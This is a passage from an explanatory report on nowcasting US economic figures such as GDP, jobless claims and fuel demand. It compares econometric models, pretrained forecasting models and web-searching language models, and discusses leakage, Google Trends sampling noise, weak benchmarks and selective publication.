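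The final nowcast was much better, off by 3.5 points. However, even with all its new features, the new model would have missed the start of the shock. On the day before the official figure of −4.8 percent for the first quarter of 2020 was released, it would have predicted growth of 0.6 percent.

These are the RMSEs of the two versions against the first official GDP figures, in percentage points:

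| Time before the GDP release | Old model, 2006–2019 | New model, 2006–2019 | New model, late 2020 to early 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two months | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| One month | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| One day | 1.2 | 1.1 | 2.8 |

Before the pandemic, the new features made little difference. Afterwards, the new model's errors were 1.9 to 2.4 times as large as before, and the last month of data did not improve its nowcasts. A constant forecast of 2 percent growth every quarter would have had an RMSE of 3.0, only slightly worse than the model's.

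About half of the model's squared error in the later period came from the first two quarters of 2022, when it predicted growth of 4.1 and 1.9 percent but the first official figures were −1.4 and −0.9 percent. In an average quarter of 2021 and 2022, new data and re-estimation also moved the nowcast more than five times as much as in an average quarter of 2017 to 2019.

All these errors come from the reconstruction, which ends before the relaunch. Almuzara and colleagues acknowledge that the model's techniques are more recent than the period they reconstructed, and they included a factor for a shock they already knew about. The nowcasts published since September 2023 are a fairer test, and they cover about 12 completed quarters. The New York Fed was still updating the nowcast on 28 August 2026, according to its *Applied Macroeconomics & Econometrics Center*. Even a good record over those quarters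 would be weak evidence of how the model will perform in the next crisis, because output did not collapse in any of them as it did in spring 2020.

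## Do pretrained forecasting models and language models nowcast better?

Pretrained forecasting models are now slightly more accurate than standard econometric models on monthly US data. In a test covering 1999 to 2024, the best one had about 5 percent less error on the typical series than an autoregressive (AR) model. Language models with web search roughly matched professional forecasters in a live test between December 2025 and May 2026. Neither test gives results for jobless claims or fuel demand, and the first left out the start of the pandemic.

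### One set of weights for every series

To nowcast claims with an AR model, an economist first estimates c and φ from past claims. A pretrained forecasting model skips this step. Its developers have already trained it on a large collection of other series, such as electricity use, web traffic and retail sales, and the economist only supplies the past values of the new one:

prediction = f(claims_1, claims_2, …, claims_T; θ)

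Here θ is the model's millions of weights, which stay the same for every series. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) calls this zero-shot forecasting, meaning prediction without estimating any parameters for the target series.

Most of these models are transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots. A transformer works on a sequence of units called tokens, which in text are words or parts of words. Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2024), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models*, describe two ways to make tokens from numbers. Here they are for six invented weeks of claims, in thousands:

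| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 216 | 220 | 214 | 218 | 252 | 240 |
| Bin (10 wide, starting at 210) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Patch (three weeks each) | A | A | A | B | B | B |

With bins, the sequence becomes 1, 2, 1, 1, 5, 4, and the difference between 214 and 218 is lost. With patches, each group of neighbouring values becomes one token, which a layer of the network converts into a list of numbers that can represent a pattern such as a sudden rise. Before either step, the model rescales the series, for example by subtracting its average and dividing by its typical swing, so that claims in the hundreds of thousands and interest rates of a few percent have similar ranges.

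Patches also save a lot of computing. A transformer calculates how relevant each token is to the others, so the work grows with the square of the number of tokens. Splitting ten years of weekly claims into 32-week patches produces about 16 tokens instead of 520, so the transformer makes about a thousandth as many comparisons.

In training, the computer hides the values after some date, compares the model's predictions with them and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. It repeats this with a huge number of series, many of them simulated. Some of the newest models predict nine percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th. For the 90th, the training penalizes an underestimate nine times as much as an overestimate of the same size. These percentiles don't show how high claims could go in the highest tenth of cases.

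A pretrained model's fixed weights are an advantage after a shock, because the extreme weeks of March 2020 cannot change them the way they distort an AR model's coefficients. Those weeks can still affect the pretrained model's predictions, because they remain in its input history and influence how the model rescales it.

### The current models

Jain and Sen (2026) introduced TimesFM-3, the newest version of Google's model, on 31 August. It has 330 million weights, and Google trained it on more than a trillion real and simulated data points. Earlier versions used only the past values of the series they were predicting, but TimesFM-3 also accepts related series, including ones already known for the period being predicted. This should suit nowcasting, because a forecaster working on a Saturday has data on most of the week's Google searches but not yet on that week's jobless claims.

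Amazon's Chronos-2, from October 2025, has 120 million weights, according to Hugging Face's *Chronos-2*. It uses patches where the first Chronos used bins, and it can use several related series at once. The small version of Salesforce's Moirai 2.0, also from 2025, has about 10 million weights. TabPFN's developers built it for tables, so its time-series version treats each date as a row, with columns for features such as the month, and predicts the missing value in the rows for future dates.

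Pretrained forecasting models do well on general benchmarks. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* reports that three of them had lower errors than every statistical or neural model listed on GIFT-Eval, a set of 97 forecasting tasks. Jain and Sen report that TimesFM-3 ranks first among pretrained models on GIFT-Eval and two other benchmarks. *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) notes that the first Chronos reportedly beat tuned statistical models on electricity data, the closest of these results to fuel demand. But gasoline demand in a crisis lacks the strong daily and weekly cycles of electricity use, which a model can learn from thousands of similar series.

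### Accuracy on monthly US data

Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar tested pretrained models on 120 monthly US series from 1985 to 2019, a period that includes the financial crisis but not the pandemic. The August 2026 version of their study adds Chronos-2 and Moirai 2.0. These are errors one month ahead, relative to an AR model:

| Model | Median series | Worst series |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.945 | 1.101 |
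| Chronos, first version | 0.961 | 1.086 |
| Factor model | 0.965 | 1.103 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 0.968 | 1.068 |
| Bayesian VAR | 0.983 | 1.158 |
| Moirai, first version | 0.999 | 1.436 |
| TimesFM, earlier version | 1.014 | 1.482 |

Chronos-2 had the lowest median error at every horizon up to a year, though its lead over the factor model one month ahead was only two percentage points. The newer version of Moirai avoided the very large errors of the first. Lag-Llama, not shown here, had an error more than seven times the AR model's on one series, so forecasters should check the output of such models before using it.

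Combining the two kinds of model also helped. Carriero and colleagues used a Bayesian VAR for the main prediction and a pretrained model to predict the VAR's error. If the VAR predicts 240,000 claims and the pretrained model predicts from the VAR's past errors that this is 5,000 too low, the combined prediction is 245,000. With the first version of Moirai, this lowered the median relative error to 0.973, from 0.983 for the VAR alone and 0.999 for Moirai alone. Fine-tuning Moirai and TimesFM on the US data hardly improved them.

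The results for 2020 to 2022 exclude forecasts made between March and June 2020, but all the models still struggled to beat the AR model. The first versions of Moirai and Chronos were about as accurate as the factor model and the VAR.

### What hindsight is worth

All these tests are affected by leakage, meaning that a model's training data contain information from after the forecast date. Developers train on data up to recent years, and Moirai's first training set included a large part of the US series in the test. A model "forecasting" 2008 may therefore have already been trained on the 2008 figures.

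Carriero and colleagues estimated how much leakage could matter by letting standard models train on the test period too. They fitted the VAR and the factor model to all the data up to December 2022, then used them to predict 1985 to 2019. Both models beat the AR model on most series and were clearly more accurate than Moirai and TimesFM. The advantage of hindsight can therefore be larger than the differences between models, although the experiment does not measure how much the pretrained models gained from leakage.

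For housing starts twelve months ahead, TimesFM's error was about half the AR model's because it predicted the collapse around 2007 almost perfectly, while the standard models' forecasts reflected it only after a delay. But TimesFM's training data included that period, so this is poor evidence that it could have predicted the collapse at the time.

Revisions cause a second kind of leakage. A model trained on today's data has learned from revised figures that nobody had at the time, such as those for jobless claims in March 2020.

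Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026) built MACROCAST to avoid both kinds. They first trained it on about ten million simulated series with trends, waves, sudden steps and spikes. Then, for each month of the test, they fitted standard econometric models to the data available at that date and trained MACROCAST further, mostly on series simulated from those models. It has only a million weights, so this second stage takes nine minutes. Some hindsight remains, because the researchers knew about 2008 and 2020 when they chose what kinds of series to simulate.

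They tested MACROCAST on 123 monthly series from August 1999 to December 2024, using the data as they stood at each date. The nowcasts below are for the current month, with errors relative to an AR model:

| Model | Median of all series | Payrolls | Unemployment rate | Industrial production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.952 | 0.777 | 0.852 | 0.937 |
| MACROCAST | 0.959 | 0.731 | 0.951 | 0.952 |
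| Factor model | 0.977 | 0.977 | 1.011 | 0.964 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 0.984 | 0.714 | 0.907 | 0.959 |
| Bayesian VAR | 1.007 | 0.964 | 0.834 | 0.919 |

MACROCAST was nearly as accurate as Chronos-2, so a pretrained model evidently does not need leaked data to beat an AR model by 4 or 5 percent. The pretrained models were by far the most accurate for payrolls, but the Bayesian VAR was the most accurate for unemployment and industrial production.

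The large gains for payrolls may be partly due to a weak benchmark. Carriero and colleagues left out the forecasts for January to June 2020 but apparently kept those months in the data used to fit the benchmark AR model. As with jobless claims, a few such months can distort the model's coefficients for years. In the test that ended in 2019, the first Moirai and TimesFM had relative errors of 0.83 and 0.82 for payrolls, which are smaller gains than those in the table.

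MACROCAST's lead over the AR model came mostly from recessions, above all from 2008 and 2009. The AR model was hard to beat in the calm years of the mid-2000s and from 2016 to 2019. Carriero and colleagues report that Guerron-Quintana, Kumar and Liang (2026) also found that Chronos-2's lead over a Bayesian VAR was largest in crises. Chronos-2 was trained after those crises, so data from them could have leaked into its training, although this is less likely because it was trained largely on simulated data.

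None of these nowcasts used weekly or daily data. The models had figures only up to the previous month, so the test does not show whether a pretrained model could use search data or early state counts better than a lasso or MIDAS regression.

### Asking a language model for the number

A language model such as GPT-5 can also predict an economic figure directly. An economist describes the figure, and the model searches the web for relevant news and data and returns an estimate. A specialized model is probably better at extending a series of numbers. In *In-Context and Few-Shots Learning for Forecasting Time Series Data* (2025), the specialized model TimesFM had a lower error than two general language models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Language models are attractive mainly because they can use information that does not come as a regular series, such as a governor's remark about how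 many people filed on Monday.

*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a live test of four language models with web search. From December 2025 to May 2026, each model nowcast 16 US indicators every hour until the official release. The test mainly compared the models' estimates with the Bloomberg consensus, the median estimate of professional economists.

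Their score measures how well a nowcast predicts the stock market's reaction to a release. Stocks tend to move when a figure differs from the consensus, so Zhao and colleagues calculated

predicted stock return = β × (nowcast − consensus) / typical surprise

where β is the past effect of a surprise in that indicator. The score is then

(C − M) / (C + M)

where M is the sum of squared errors of these predicted returns and C is the same sum for the consensus, which always implies a return of zero. A positive score means that the model did better than the consensus.

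GPT-5 scored +0.004, statistically tied with the consensus. The other three models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3, scored below the consensus, although two of the three beat a standard time-series model. The language models tended to do better than the consensus on production and housing and worse on consumer spending and inflation. Every model scored close to zero on payrolls and unemployment.

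A tie on this score is weaker evidence than it sounds, because stocks also move for other reasons and even large differences in accuracy can produce scores near zero. Suppose surprises explain a tenth of the variation in returns around the releases. Someone who knew every official figure in advance would then reduce the squared error only from 100 to 90 and would score 10 / 190 = 0.05.

Zhao and colleagues also simulated hourly one-dollar bets in prediction markets based on the nowcasts. For GDP, three of the four language models earned more than the Atlanta Fed's nowcast but less than the New York Fed's. For consumer prices, the Cleveland Fed and the Bloomberg consensus beat all four. GPT-5's 1,423 bets on a single GDP release are not independent tests, because the same official number decided them all.

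The test included the first weeks of the 2026 oil shock. On 8 April, GPT-5's nowcast of March inflation jumped from about 2.7 to 3 percent, close to the figure published two days later. That morning, the EIA had reported an unexpectedly large fall in gasoline stocks, and in the afternoon the Federal Reserve published minutes that warned of higher inflation. Either could have caused the jump. This is a plausible example of a language model using weekly fuel data, but it is a single case, which the researchers picked afterwards.

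In July and August 2026, Zhao and colleagues compared a single Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a team in which one copy researched the figure and another checked it. The single model scored −0.080 and the team +0.020. The single model departed too far from economists' consensus forecast, by an average of 0.97 typical surprises, while the actual figures departed from it by 0.62. Its departures were in the right direction only 38 percent of the time. The team's departures averaged 0.26 and were in the right direction 54 percent of the time. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from staying closer to the consensus. All the language models in these tests date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

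### Turning news into a predictor

Another approach uses a language model only to read text and a regression to make the prediction. Suppose a model labels 60 of a week's 200 news articles as suggesting more layoffs, 20 as suggesting fewer and 120 as suggesting neither. The week's index is (60 − 20) / 200 = 0.20. An economist can add this index to an AR or MIDAS model like any other series, and the regression estimates its weight. The same method works for central bank reports, although they appear too rarely to help much with a weekly figure.

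In a 2023 study that Carriero and colleagues describe, Bybee gave a language model past articles from the *Wall Street Journal* and turned its answers into a series of economic expectations. Chen and colleagues (2025) used ChatGPT to calculate a news sentiment ratio that helped predict stock returns. Neither result shows that such an index would improve nowcasts of jobless claims. There is reason for caution, because daily news and financial series often made claims nowcasts worse when Borup and colleagues tested them.

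Leakage can also affect language models that sort articles, though this seems safer than asking them for a forecast. A model trained on text from after March 2020 may classify an ambiguous article from late February as a sign of layoffs because it has learned what happened next. The index would then rise earlier than it could have in real time.

### Memorized figures and clean tests

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) tested whether language models had memorized economic data by asking a model for specific past values of economic and financial series. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) reports that the model often reproduced values from before its training cutoff almost exactly. Neither telling the model to ignore everything after a certain date nor masking identifying details in the question prevented this. *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs* (2025) adds that the exact recall stopped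 at the cutoff.

These results cast doubt on any impressive forecast a model makes for a period before its training cutoff. For example, Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici (2024) found that a language model's inflation forecasts had lower squared errors than the Survey of Professional Forecasters at most horizons. Part of that advantage may have come from memory if the model had learned the later inflation figures in training. Even without recalling exact figures, a model that had learned that millions of Americans lost their jobs in March 2020 would have an advantage over nowcasts made that month.

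The cleanest solution is to record each forecast before the official release, as Zhao and colleagues did. When they let the models keep running for five days after a release, the estimates moved to the published figure, which shows how easily a web search can reveal the answer. They also checked whether the models were simply copying the Bloomberg consensus or the Federal Reserve's nowcasts and found no evidence of it. A researcher can instead test a model only on periods after its training cutoff, but must then prevent it from searching newer pages. *Large Language Models* (2024) argues that economists can manage leakage through their choice of model and research design.

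None of these studies cleanly tests nowcasts of weekly jobless claims or fuel demand. Both studies by Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar include initial claims among their monthly series but do not report separate results for claims. Zhao and colleagues' 16 indicators include neither jobless claims nor fuel demand.

Researchers can already test how well some pretrained models predict fuel demand during a real shock that is not in their training data. Chronos-2 and Moirai 2.0 came out before the Iran war began in February 2026, so their original weights cannot have been trained on data from the oil shock. A researcher could give them EIA's weekly figures up to each date and compare their predictions with a naive forecast. TimesFM-3 would not suit this test, because Google released it in August and its training data may include data from the spring.

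It is harder to judge these models on jobless claims, because only 13 weeks of claims were published between TimesFM-3's release and early December 2026, and claims have not surged since any of the models came out. A pretrained model that used only past claims would also have missed the surge of March 2020, as the AR models did. Search data might have helped, but we don't know how the model would have responded to a sevenfold rise in searches. A language model might have found the partial state counts that Goldsmith-Pinkham and Sojourner used, but rerunning March 2020 can't show whether it would have used them well, because every current language model's training data includes what happened that month.

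## How far can the reported gains be trusted?

Search data seem to improve nowcasts of jobless claims, but the published error ratios often make the improvement look larger or more consistent than it is. From 2017 to 2019, PRISM's error was half that of the naive forecast but only 10 percent lower than that of PRISM without search data. In the longer test by Borup and colleagues, the years before the pandemic probably account for less than 1 percent of the total squared error.

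### A few weeks can decide the result

That test covered about 292 weeks, from January 2015 to August 2020. From Thursday on, the autoregressive (AR) benchmark had an RMSE of 352,507 for raw claims, so its squared errors add up to 292 × 352,507², or about 36.3 trillion. Borup and colleagues give no separate figure for the calm years, but the naive forecast's RMSE in PRISM's test for 2017 to 2019 was about 28,000. If the AR model's RMSE was the same in the 261 weeks before 2020, its squared errors for those weeks would add up to 261 × 28,000², or about 0.2 trillion, which is 0.6 percent of the total. This calculation is only an illustration because it combines figures from two studies with different benchmarks.

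Under the same assumption, a model that halved the AR model's errors in all 261 calm weeks would lower the RMSE for the whole test by only 0.2 percent. A model with errors twice as large as the AR model's in every calm week could still have a relative error of 0.434, the same as the five-model average on the Monday before the release.

The errors are just as concentrated within a single study. In *Forecasting unemployment using Internet search data via PRISM*, the naive forecast's squared errors for the three weeks to 4 April 2020 add up to more than 130 times the total for 2017 to 2019.

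Much of the gain in Larson and Sinclair's ten-week test comes from a single week. The weeks ending 21 and 28 March account for 90 percent of the national AR model's squared error. Over the full test, the panel model based on emergency declarations had an RMSE 0.62 times the AR model's. Without the week ending 28 March, the ratio is 0.90, and the two models' mean absolute errors differ by only about 5,000 claims. The panel model may also have had data for its 28 March estimate that a forecaster did not yet have.

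Reporting errors by period shows whether a gain is consistent. PRISM's developers reported them for each year from 2007 to 2019, and PRISM's error was roughly half the naive forecast's in every year. At a referee's suggestion, they also plotted a running total of each benchmark's squared error minus PRISM's. The line climbs steadily if the gain is regular and takes a single large step if it comes from one good episode.

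### Every download of search data is different

Google calculates its search index from a random sample of about 1 percent of searches, so two people who request the same term can get different numbers. The noise is greater for less popular terms. If people search for a term 10,000 times a day, the sample contains about 100 of those searches, and the typical sampling error is 1 / √100, or 10 percent. For a term with a million daily searches, it is 1 percent.

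In *The Proper Use of Google Trends in Forecasting Models*, Medeiros and Pires (2021) downloaded the index for "GDP Growth" several times for the same ten years. The correlation between two downloads was only 0.52 to 0.66 for the US and 0.50 to 0.56 for Brazil. When they compared averages of seven downloads, the correlations rose to 0.95 for the US and 0.92 for Brazil.

Suppose each download is the true index plus independent noise. A correlation of 0.58 then means that 58 percent of the variation in one download is real, and a regression on it would estimate only 58 percent of the true coefficient. For an average of k downloads, the share is

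k × 0.58 / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.58)

With seven downloads this is 91 percent, and with the ten that Borup and colleagues averaged it is 93 percent.

The luck of the download can also change a model's apparent accuracy. Medeiros and Pires used a lasso and pandemic-related searches to nowcast severe respiratory illness in Brazil in 2020, with eight downloads of the same terms:

| RMSE | New cases | Deaths |
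|---|---|---|
| Best single download | 901 | 144 |
| Average of the eight RMSEs | 1,058 | 159 |
| Worst single download | 1,341 | 175 |
| Model using the averaged downloads | 889 | 149 |

For new cases, the worst download gave an error 49 percent higher than the best. The target was not jobless claims, but the difference is large compared with the 10 percent gain from adding searches to PRISM in 2017 to 2019. A researcher who downloads the data once cannot tell how much of a gain that small comes from a lucky sample.

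Economists disagree about how serious a problem it is that Google Trends' historical values keep changing. Van Norden, in *Big Data and Fake Forecasts*, objected that the changes make it impossible to replicate results based on Google Trends, and gave as an example the data Choi and Varian had used to predict jobless claims. Varian replied in *Can Google Trends Data Be Replicated?* that the "Welfare" series from 2011 and a new download from 2017 were similar after he corrected for the different scaling. Both can be right, because the "Welfare" series covers a whole category of searches and should be much less noisy than the series for a rarely searched phrase. Varian still advises researchers to save the data they used.

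Cebrián and Domenech found in *Simulating the inconsistencies of Google Trends data* that averaging only partly removes the error for less popular terms. Averaging is also harder in a live nowcast than in a study, because Google stores results for a day and returns the same numbers to repeated requests.

Long daily series can also accumulate errors where blocks of data are joined. Google provides daily data only in short blocks, so Borup and colleagues joined seven-month blocks that overlapped by a month, which takes about 30 joins for 2005 to 2020. If each join shifts the level by a random 2 percent, the typical error between the two ends is 2 × √30, or about 11 percent. In *Obtaining consistent time series from Google Trends*, Eichenauer, Indergand and colleagues (2022) found that raw daily data fail to capture long-run trends, and developed a procedure to correct both this and the sampling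 noise.

### How later information gets into a test

PRISM's developers nowcast claims from 2007 on using a list of search terms from January 2018, which a forecaster in 2007 could not have had. The advantage is probably small, because Google chose the terms for their correlation with searches for "unemployment", not with claims.

PRISM's developers also compared several settings on the same years that they used for the main test. These are the errors for 2007 to 2016, relative to the naive forecast:

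| Setting | PRISM's choice | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Data used for fitting | 3 years: 0.493 | 2 years: 0.540; 4 years: 0.502 |
| Penalty | Lasso: 0.493 | Ridge: 0.543; elastic net: 0.497 |
| Weekly discount factor | 0.985: 0.493 | 0.95: 0.540; no discount: 0.515 |

PRISM's chosen settings had the lowest error in every row, so its reported error of 0.493 slightly overstates its accuracy. But even the worst alternative settings gave an error of 0.543, lower than the best competing method's 0.588. The choice of settings therefore cannot explain PRISM's lead, at least when only one setting changes at a time.

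Seasonal adjustment can let later information into earlier data in a way that is harder to notice. Suppose a researcher has search data for 2016 to 2020 and estimates the seasonal effect for late March as that week's average excess over the rest of the year. If the excess is 0 in the first four years and 60 in 2020, the average is 12. Subtracting it creates a dip of 12 in late March of each year from 2016 to 2019, caused entirely by the pandemic. Claims adjusted the same way would dip in the same weeks, so a model fitted to 2016 to 2019 would find a relationship between searches and claims that was not in the data at the time.

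Borup and colleagues avoided this by redoing the seasonal adjustment of the search data every week, using only the data available by then. They also chose their search terms using only data from before the test period. Varian now recommends leaving the predictors unadjusted and adjusting the prediction instead.

Revisions to the data change a nowcast's measured error as well as its inputs. Borup and colleagues made their predictions from the claims data available at each date, but measured the errors against revised figures. For seasonally adjusted claims in the week ending 28 March 2020, a nowcast of 6.4 million would have been 248,000 too low against the first published figure, 467,000 too low against the revision a week later, and 415,000 too high against the figure published in April 2021.

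### Weak benchmarks

The same model can appear to reduce errors by half or by a tenth, depending on what it is compared with. PRISM beats the naive forecast largely because it handles the seasonal pattern, so only a comparison with PRISM without searches measures what the searches add. A seasonal model can also be a weak benchmark. The seasonal AR model in the same test was no better than the naive forecast, even though seasonal swings account for most of the variation in raw claims.

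Borup and colleagues compared their models with an AR model that uses one past value of claims and no seasonal terms. They defend it as a relevant benchmark partly because it clearly beat a "naïve" model, which predicts the average of past claims rather than the last published value. Repeating the last value would probably have been more accurate than their AR model over the whole test. They also report that extra lags made little difference, so a longer AR model would not have been a much stronger benchmark. A version of their own models without the search terms would have been more informative, as it was for PRISM.

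### The economists' consensus

The median forecast of professional economists, who can account for a hurricane, a factory closure or a holiday that falls in an unusual week, is a harder benchmark to beat. For the week ending 26 August 2017, the news service MNI collected eight forecasts of jobless claims, with a median of 236,000 and a standard deviation of 3,200. The official figure, listed in MNI's *US Data*, was also 236,000.

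Economists can disagree much more in unusual weeks. In late September 2017, after Hurricanes Harvey and Irma, MNI's ten forecasts ranged from 250,000 to 300,000, with a standard deviation of 15,100. Economists can also all be wrong. In July 2021, they predicted 350,000 claims, but the first official figure was 419,000, according to Marketplace's *When economic predictions are wrong* (2021).

Two outcomes are far too few to estimate the consensus forecast's typical error. Borup and colleagues, Larson and Sinclair, and PRISM's developers did not use the consensus as a benchmark, so we cannot tell from their results whether a search model would have improved on economists' expectations. MNI sent out its August survey on a Tuesday, two days before the release, so a fair comparison would use a model's backcast from that Tuesday.

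A model can be less accurate than the consensus and still be useful. One way to check is the regression

official figure − consensus = c × (nowcast − consensus) + error

The best estimate is the consensus plus c times the nowcast minus the consensus, or consensus + c × (nowcast − consensus). If c is zero, the nowcast adds nothing. If c is 0.3, a consensus of 236,000 and a nowcast of 246,000 give a best estimate of 236,000 + 0.3 × 10,000 = 239,000.

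### What a significance test can establish in ten weeks

Larson and Sinclair's panel had a mean absolute error of 671,228, which is 28 percent lower than the national AR model's 933,113. That difference was not significant in their Diebold-Mariano test, but the panel's advantage over both search models was.

The comparison with the AR model was inconclusive because the difference between the models' errors varied widely and the test covered only ten weeks. The panel's error was on average 262,000 claims smaller than the AR model's, but the weekly difference had a standard deviation of 947,000. If the weeks were independent, the standard error of the average difference would be 947,000 / √10, or about 300,000, which is larger than the 262,000 difference. The average difference would reach twice its standard error only after about 52 weeks like these. The lack of a significant result is therefore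 not evidence that the models were equally accurate.

It is generous to assume that the weekly errors are independent, because a model that adapts too slowly tends to miss in the same direction for several weeks. Larson and Sinclair also tried six other models, and testing many models makes it more likely that one looks better by luck.

Tests over longer periods can detect much smaller differences. Search data made PRISM slightly more accurate in 2017 to 2019, and the probability of a difference that large arising by chance was less than one in a hundred million. The versions of PRISM with and without search data make similar errors in most weeks, so even a small regular advantage can be detected. But the statistical test does not measure how much the result would change if the search data were downloaded again.

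Some significance tests do not measure accuracy directly. Borup and colleagues used an adjusted comparison:

(AR model's miss)² − (search model's miss)² + (difference between the two predictions)²

The last term adjusts for the noise that estimating many coefficients adds to the larger model's predictions. Suppose the AR model predicts 220, the search model predicts 240 and the official figure is 225, all in thousands. The result is 25 − 225 + 400 = +200, which counts in favour of the search model although its error is three times as large. The result is positive whenever the search model's prediction differs from the AR model's in the direction of the official figure, even if it overshoots.

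With this measure, the search models had a significant advantage even in weeks when the government had no strict pandemic rules or was easing them, though it was more than a thousand times smaller than in the other weeks. This suggests that searches contain some information in calmer times, but the nowcasts were not necessarily more accurate.

### Results that nobody published

Larson and Sinclair published a finding that search data did not help, but other researchers may have dropped projects with similar results. Niesert, Oorschot and colleagues wrote in *Can Google Search Data Help Predict Macroeconomic Series?* that earlier work had shown the value of searches mainly on the data used to fit the models, and had not settled whether searches help out of sample.

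Selective publication can exaggerate a real effect as well as create a false one. Suppose search data truly reduce errors by 3 percent, each study measures the reduction with a standard error of 5 percentage points, and researchers publish only if they find a reduction of at least 9.8 percent, the usual significance threshold for that standard error. About one study in eleven would be published, and the average published gain would be 12 percent, four times the true one. Nobody knows how many unpublished tests of search data exist, so researchers cannot correct the published results for this.

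Publishing every nowcast before the official release would avoid much of the problem, because the failures would remain public. In January 2021, Borup and colleagues were building a website to do this daily for jobless claims.
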